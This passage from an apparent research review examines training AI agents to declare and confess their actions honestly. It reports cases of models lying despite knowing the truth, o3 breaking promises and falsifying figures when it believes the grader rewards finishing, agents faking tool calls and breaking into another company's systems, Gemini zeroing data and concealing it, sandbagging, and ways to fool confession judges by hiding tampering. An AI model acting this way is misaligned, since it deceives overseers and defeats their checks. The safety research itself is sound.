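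The collapsed models still represented the difference between true and false conclusions, though their answers no longer reflected it. On the easier puzzles, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training and applied it unchanged afterwards. In ten collapsed models, it still ranked a random true conclusion above a random false one 92–99% of the time. This is evidence that the models' false answers were dishonest rather than mistaken.

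These models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps. Many of the results near the threshold come from a single run. The models judged puzzles and other people's code, so the experiments don't show how often an agent would learn to bluff about its own tool calls.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). In July 2026, they tested for it in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

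The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, because a model told directly what the grader rewards might recognise a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished at any cost. A model that prioritised its developers' wishes would be more honest after training on the first set, and one that prioritised the grader would be more honest after the second.

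Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, based on about 300 attempts per figure:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

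The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it had read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership would count a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it may not be typical.

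A promise not to use a tool is close to a declaration. In a second test, which concerned reports, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures for a regulator. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

Højmark and colleagues conclude that a reward-seeking model may be honest only because it believes honesty is being graded. Such a model can earn the same rewards as an honest one, like the "evaluation simulator" that Friedl and colleagues describe. Further training against lies may only teach it to recognize when graders check for them. If it later decides that nobody is grading, or that the grader can't see a particular effect, it no longer has a reason to be honest. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it directly, because it varied what the grader rewards, not whether a grader was present.

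The evidence also comes from one training run of a 2025 model. Training on the documents may have affected the model in other ways, although an effect common to both versions wouldn't explain why the gap grew.

The evidence for each link between rewards and false reports is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A final-state reward can pay a false report in full | Shown in recorded runs |
| Paying more for a claim that nobody can check teaches models to make it | Shown in training experiments on small models, but not for reports on their own actions |
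| Reinforcement learning can make honesty depend more on the grader | Shown in one training run of o3 |
| Rewards for looking finished cause commercial agents' false reports | Inferred, though OpenAI gives this explanation for o3 |
| Honesty lapses when the model thinks nobody is grading | Inferred |

### Reward integrity

Letting the grader read the whole trace instead of only the report is a natural remedy, but an agent may be able to tamper with the trace. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

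*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a standard of "reward integrity". A reward meets this standard if it is given only for what the agent did, and a grader checks every requirement, including those on how the work is done, against evidence the agent can't write.

In Ghosh's environments, released in November 2026, an agent can act only through channels that record its actions. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, signs each command before it runs and each network request before the agent gets a reply. The operating system reports any attempt to open a forbidden file, and the services the agent uses keep their own logs. Afterwards, a grading program with no network access computes the reward from this signed record alone. It classifies actions by their effects, so an agent can't escape detection by rewording a command.

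One task tests honest reporting directly by having the agent write code that sorts software version numbers, run 17 tests and report the result. One test contains a mistake that makes every correct solution fail, so the honest report is that the tests failed. The grading program compares the report with the signed result of the last test run on the final code, and reruns the tests' checks itself in case the agent faked the output. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 16 attempts.

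In a harder task, the agent must replace a leaked access key without opening two locations that hold other services' secrets. Three Claude models made eight attempts each, and they opened a forbidden file in 11 of the 24. Usually this happened because the agent searched the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, and the search opened every file. Some agents hid the forbidden file from the search results, apparently taking "don't open" to mean "don't show". A grader that checked only the final state would have missed all 11 violations, and an agent could have sincerely reported that it had respected the limit.

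Adding a paragraph that repeated the limit and explained that searches count toward it reduced the violations to 0 of 24. The paragraph changed both the wording and the position of the reminder, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

The recording is fairly cheap. The 48 attempts in this comparison cost $6.02 in model fees, and grading them required no further model calls. But each attempt needs three extra containers (isolated programs running alongside the agent), and every action waits for a signature. Designing the graders is harder. Ghosh wrote 40 scripted cheats that had to score 0, and still found gaps. One script that hid the new key by writing it backwards in a file at first received full reward.

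Ghosh tested the graders but didn't train a model with them, so it is unknown whether these rewards make agents more honest. An agent trained against the graders might also find gaps that the scripts missed. The grading program checks only a few fixed lines of each report, so an agent could still make false claims elsewhere.

The default reward is also zero unless every requirement is met. On an earlier version of the sorting task, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, failed all three attempts but honestly reported in two of them that its tests had failed. Those two attempts received zero, just as they would have if the reports had been false. Ghosh's grading program scores each requirement separately, so a developer could reward an honest report even when the code is wrong.

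## Training reports that are rewarded only for honesty

Rewarding an agent for finishing a task also rewards everything it writes along the way, including a false final report. One way to avoid this is to ask the agent for a second account of its work and reward that account only for honesty. Researchers have trained models to give honest accounts after the work. A similar method for declarations, which the agent makes before it acts, would have to combine parts from several publications. Unlike a report, an honest declaration can also stop the agent from acting, which makes the training harder.

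### Confessions

OpenAI calls its version of the second account a "confession". *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a January post on the company's alignment blog, describes the method. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met and analyses whether its answer met them. It also lists any uncertainties, safety issues and judgement calls.

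A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on the task without the grader detecting it therefore keeps its reward, and gets more for admitting that it cheated. The judge doesn't need to be given the right answer to the task, so OpenAI can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special tests of honesty.

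The judge can be fooled too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then pays better than trying. Afterwards, let h be the chance that the confession judge accepts a false denial, and q the chance that it accepts an honest admission. The model does better to admit the cheating whenever

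q > h.

Even if a denial would succeed half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest admissions. Barak and colleagues expect this acceptance rate to be high because the model can show exactly how it cheated, so the judge only has to confirm that one fault rather than search the whole answer for others.

This reasoning works for many side effects. For example, an agent that emailed six people can point to six entries in the mail log. It works much less well for hidden effects, as a reader showed in the online discussion of Barak and colleagues' post. If the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it, then q is 0.95 and h is 0.999. The model gets more reward on average by confessing to a few trivial faults and leaving out the tampering. Unless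 the judge got better at understanding admissions, it would have to catch more than 5% of the concealed cases to make confessing to the tampering more rewarding.

Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the model, and a heavy penalty for leaving out any tampering or judgement call. They also argued that a model that can't perfectly predict what the judge will miss is safer telling the truth. That argument depends on the judge's mistakes being hard to predict, and Friedl and colleagues' theorems cover the case where they aren't.

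### A weak judge and a word count

In one experiment, Barak and colleagues deliberately used a weak judge model to score both the answers and the confessions. They asked a model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as 12 and 18 in turn. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence, so a sentence might end in "(12)" whatever its real length.

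As the model learned such tricks, the judge became worse at spotting failed answers. But the confessions became more accurate throughout training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had met the word counts, so it wasn't simply claiming to have failed every time.

The experiment shows that a judge can reward truthful admissions even while the model is fooling it about the task. But the post doesn't include a comparison run with the same task reward and no confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rewarding confessions. The failures were also easy to confirm once the model had reported them, which may not be true of an undeclared effect in somebody else's system.

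### Confessions before and after training

For the blog post, Barak and colleagues also compared confessions from before and after a newer training run. They used several tests that differed from the training tasks, each with its own definition of bad behaviour. A separate judge then sorted the confessions by whether the model

- admitted that the bad behaviour had made it fail an objective,
- mentioned the behaviour without connecting it to a failed objective,
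- was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred,
- didn't mention it, or
- denied it.

Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to report that it had failed an objective and less likely to report that it was unsure. This could reflect either greater honesty or more careful checking, since a model that reports being unsure may not be hiding anything. An overseer would welcome either, but more careful checking wouldn't help if the model had a reason to conceal what it found.

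In one test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Fewer of its confessions on this test counted as full admissions after training. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline. In these, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

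A reader objected that this was still a regression, and that it occurred in a rare case where researchers had good evidence of the model's motive. Barak and colleagues agreed that it needed more study before they deployed confessions, and that confessions currently reveal what a model did better than why it did it. For side effects, what the agent did is usually more urgent. But an overseer who learns that an agent deleted a folder will also want to know whether the deletion was an accident before trusting the agent with another folder.

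Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions in the confession request without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They think the model's private reasoning is more likely to reveal such problems. Anthropic describes a case from a study of models that sabotage research they object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced some of an experiment's data with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. A report form that covered only whether the run finished would have missed the sabotage.

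### Learning honesty from small mistakes

Self-report fine-tuning uses example conversations instead of a reward. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions. The model answers correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The training covered both of the model's turns, so the model learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

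Li and colleagues then tested whether this honesty carried over to agents with secret instructions. In one of the four tasks, an agent organised a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In another, it booked flights for a conference but secretly used only American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive. The agents were told to keep these objectives confidential. Each task lasted 20 to 150 turns, and Li and colleagues ran each one 20 times with the hidden objective and 20 times without.

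Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and one that it didn't. The fine-tuned model's answers had an average F1 score of 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never admitted a hidden goal. Open-ended questions were harder. To score the answers, they divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it appeared in at least half of ten interrogations. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, giving the fine-tuned model a harmless cover story didn't reduce what it revealed.

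The F1 score of 0.98 measures whether an agent will reveal its instructions, not whether it can say which of its tool calls worked. An admission counted as correct if the agent had received a hidden objective, whether or not it had carried it out, and agents completed these objectives in 45% to 100% of runs. The training did not significantly change how often agents completed them.

An honest answer also required the model to disobey the instruction to keep the objective secret. Fine-tuning made the model less obedient in general. When system and user instructions conflicted, it followed the system's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but wasn't the main cause. They also caution that the results may not extend to objectives that a model learns in training rather than from its instructions.

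### What the examples have to match

In one follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues used questions so difficult that GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, presumably because it believed that answer. They trained one copy to judge its answers by the truth and another to judge them by its own belief, even where that meant defending a mistake. Training on the truth mostly eliminated the carry-over to hidden objectives, and training on the model's belief restored much of it. Similarly, if a developer trains an agent to declare effects it had no grounds to expect, the declarations would be accurate, but the agent might not learn to report what it believes.

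The method also makes the model's answers less accurate. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested the original fine-tuned model on simple factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly. It got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1 on a repeat attempt. Replacing the invented wrong answers in the training data with mistakes that GPT-4.1 really makes kept the error rate down to 11%, but much less of the honesty carried over to hidden objectives.

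The researchers suspected that the model believed its own mistakes, so admitting them taught it nothing about lying. But the results were nearly the same for mistakes it strongly believed and mistakes it rarely made, so the reason is still unclear. All the experiments used GPT-4.1, mostly with a single training run per version.

A developer could avoid the damage by keeping the honest model separate from the one that does the work. Li and colleagues tried this by showing transcripts from the original GPT-4.1 to the fine-tuned model and asking about them as if they were its own. The fine-tuned model still did much better than the original, but a cover story could now mislead it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is active only while the model reports. Training the adapter can't change how the model does its work,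 because the adapter is off while the model works.

### A training loop for declarations

These methods all produce reports. The following loop would train declarations instead. It is a construction from published parts, not a system that anyone has tested as a whole:

1. Choose a task in a simulated environment that software can copy, reset and fully inspect.
2. Let the agent propose a tool call, then ask it to declare the effects before the call runs. For each effect, the agent gives the operation, the object and a probability.
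3. Run the call in a sandbox, whatever the agent declared.
4. Compute the state diff with the checking procedure described earlier.
5. Score the declaration against the diff with a proper scoring rule.
6. Use this score to train only the declaration, and the task reward to train only the agent's other work.
7. Test the agent on tools that it never saw in training.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) is the closest published precedent for steps 3 to 5. Before any training on task rewards, a model acted in an environment and predicted the next observation after each action. It received a reward of 1 if the prediction was close enough in meaning to the real observation, and 0 otherwise. On τ²-Bench, Qwen3-8B's average success rose from 31.9% to 38.8%. Further training on task rewards raised it to 43.7%, compared with 38.0% for task rewards alone. As Che and colleagues'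 audit showed, better task results don't prove that a model's forecasts have improved. The reward also covers only the environment's reply, so the declaration loop needs a state diff.

*Software World Models* (2026) comes closer to addressing side effects. It trains a model on real executions to predict whether changing a piece of software will break other programs that depend on it, including ones outside the agent's workspace.

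### Scoring the declarations

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.99 that cancelling the meeting will delete the event, 0.9 that it will email the attendees and 0.6 that it will release the room. All three happen. Adding up the Brier losses gives

0.01² + 0.1² + 0.4² ≈ 0.17.

If effects missing from the declaration count as having a stated probability of 0, an agent that declares only the deletion loses about 2. This penalizes omission heavily but may penalize padding too little. Listing nine effects that never happen, each with a stated probability of 1%, would add only 0.0009 to the loss. Listing an effect at its true probability p reduces the loss by p² on average, so the agent would do best to list everything it could think of.

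Limiting how many effects the agent can list would keep the list readable, but the agent would then fill it with trivial effects that are almost certain and leave out unlikely disasters. The developer could give serious effects more weight and ask directly about the worst ones, such as whether the call might delete shared data. Like a confession, this form would work best for dangers the developer had thought of.

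The training method can distort the probabilities as well. Standard GRPO, applied here to several declarations for the same call, divides the differences between their scores by the spread. Suppose the real risk of deletion is 0.3, and one declaration says 0.2 while another says 0.4. They are equally far from the truth, so training should favour neither. The table shows the advantage of the one that says 0.4:

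| | Deletion happens (30%) | No deletion (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dividing by the spread | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Dividing by the spread | +1 | −1 | −0.4 |

The division gives a rare outcome no more influence than a common one. Training would push every estimate below one half towards zero, so an agent that should declare a 30% risk would learn to declare almost none. The developer should therefore leave out the division when training the agent's declarations.

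One benefit of comparing declarations within a group is that the agent isn't penalised for missing an effect it couldn't have known about. If a hidden workflow causes an effect that none of the declarations mentioned, they all lose the same amount, so their advantages don't change.

Filtering out easy training examples could also distort the agent's reports. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* discards 90% of the examples that a simple predictor always gets right, so that training concentrates on harder ones. Suppose 1,000 calls look identical, but ten of them send an email. The predictor would always predict no email, so the filter would keep all ten exceptions and about 99 of the other 990 calls. The share of calls that send an email would rise from 1% to about 9%, and the agent would learn to exaggerate the risk. Counting each remaining easy example ten times would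 correct this.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

A developer who adds the two scores and uses the total for the whole run still trains the declaration to help finish the task. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, show how such spillover affects reports. They taught small models to admit failure on arithmetic puzzles, then trained them further, rewarding only correct answers. An admission of failure normally comes with a wrong answer, so it receives the same low score. In all 517 groups they examined for this effect, the reward counted against admitting failure.

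Shielding the report from the task reward raised the rate of admissions by an average of 0.19 in three pairs of runs. But in larger follow-ups, shielding didn't reliably reduce the large differences between training runs. Twenty runs of the same procedure on Qwen2.5-1.5B solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. When Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same saved point and changed only the random sampling, the final rate of admissions still ranged from 11% to 88%. Limited tests of two other model families didn't show such a large spread, so the problem may be smaller in other models.

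A developer using the declaration loop should therefore train the agent several times and measure each version's declarations separately. Feng and colleagues made their runs more consistent by penalising drift from the starting model on failed attempts. This cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089, though the small models solved somewhat fewer puzzles.

They also found that rewarding a report directly can strengthen it only while the model still produces such reports at least occasionally. If an agent never declares the emails it sends, a score for declaring them has nothing to reinforce, so the training loop should start with example declarations that cover every kind of effect.

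The last step matters because an agent can memorize the effects of its training tools, much as EffectWorld's models learned which tools needed confirmation. The unseen tools should include some with incomplete or false descriptions. An agent that has learned to declare honestly should state what it doesn't know about these tools, even though it can't predict their effects.

### When the declaration has consequences

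The loop's main weakness is that it separates the agent's declaration from its success at the task, though the two are connected in use. A confession comes after the work and doesn't affect the task reward. A declaration comes before the call, but in the loop it doesn't affect the task reward either, because the sandbox runs the call whatever the agent says. In a live system, an overseer who reads "this will email six people" may block the call, and the agent then can't finish the task, as in the threshold example.

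This connection can return when the developer trains the agent with an approval step. With one reward for the whole run, training would reinforce declarations that avoid a block by leaving out the emails. Shielding the declarations from the task reward removes that direct pressure, but the reward still shapes the agent's earlier steps. An agent that opens the calendar event sees six attendees and has to declare the emails, while an agent that never opens it can honestly say that it doesn't know of any attendees. If the overseer approves the second declaration more often, training will teach the agent not to open the event.

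Strict separation makes this worse, since the declaration score can't reward the agent for checking first. The developer could give read-only calls some credit for the accuracy of the declaration that follows, but these calls would then have two purposes, and the agent might make many unnecessary ones to improve its score.

The connection could also affect an agent without any further training. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed its promises and reports according to what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar agent might distinguish a declaration that someone will score from one that determines whether the agent can continue. Barak and colleagues hope that enough training can make honest confession a reflex. But they expect that a model with this reflex might try to get around it by writing misleading material into its own context before it confesses, and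 they don't yet know how to prevent this. A separate adapter for declarations has the same weakness, because the adapter reads what the main model has written.

Consequences for what a model reports can also change its behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. *hacktrace* (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, with a penalty based on a probe of the model's self-report. In longer runs with a heavy penalty, the average share of empty solutions rose from 41% to 90%. When the penalty was based on the paper's own cheating detector instead, the share fell from 26% to 21%. An agent penalised for declaring a risky call might similarly stop proposing calls, including useful ones.

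A developer could reduce the agent's stake in getting a call approved by rewarding it when an honest declaration leads to a justified block. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests a related idea by rewarding models for choosing a safe fallback over a likely mistake. In the game Minesweeper, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised success from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. With the same reward but a different training algorithm, the model always took the fallback and never won. An agent might likewise propose bad calls to earn the reward for being blocked, so the reward would have to depend on whether the agent had a safer way to do the task.

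Researchers could measure the problem by giving an agent the same calls under two conditions. In one, they would tell it that its declarations are only for the record, and in the other that an overseer will use them to allow or block each call. They would run every call in a sandbox. If recall drops when the declarations have consequences, the honesty the agent learned in training hasn't fully carried over.

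### Whether admission excuses misconduct

A model trained with confessions keeps its reward for cheating and can earn another for admitting it, which might teach it that cheating is acceptable as long as it confesses. In principle the confession reward doesn't favor cheating, because a model that behaved well can earn it by honestly reporting that. But Barak and colleagues expect obvious misconduct to be especially easy to confess convincingly. If the judge accepted 99% of honest admissions and 90% of honest reports of good work, adding the confession reward to the task reward would give the cheating model an average advantage of 0.09. Keeping the two rewards separate removes this advantage but not the original reward for cheating.

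That original reward can do harm by itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared ordinary training on coding tasks with training that rewarded cheating. A model trained to follow assigned rules cheated on one coding benchmark 0.5% of the time after ordinary training and 52% of the time after training that rewarded cheating. A model whose rules came with an appeal to values cheated 6.4% and 13% of the time, respectively. Ordinary coding training also raised the rate of lying on the MASK benchmark, from 18.6% to 25.2% for the first model and from 18.2% to 22.7% for the second.

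Other experiments suggest that permitting misconduct can limit how far it spreads. In "inoculation prompting", developers request the bad behaviour during training and then remove the request. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that a model trained entirely on cheating solutions cheated less afterwards if the training prompts had asked for cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time during training with such a prompt, and almost never after it was removed.

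These results don't settle whether rewarding confessions makes models cheat more. The models stopped cheating when the permission was removed, but an agent that has to declare or confess its actions would see the request to do so every time it worked, and it may have learned to treat that request as permission. Neither experiment rewarded models for admitting anything, and Barak and colleagues' post doesn't compare how often models misbehaved with and without confession training. A direct test would train two copies of a model on tasks where cheating is possible, reward only one for confessing, and compare how often each cheats.

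In the declaration loop, the agent would repeatedly see destructive calls run safely in the sandbox, and might learn that declaring an effect is enough to justify it. The developer can guard against this by adding the kind of fixed penalty described earlier to the task reward. That penalty applies to an unrequested effect whether or not the agent declared it.
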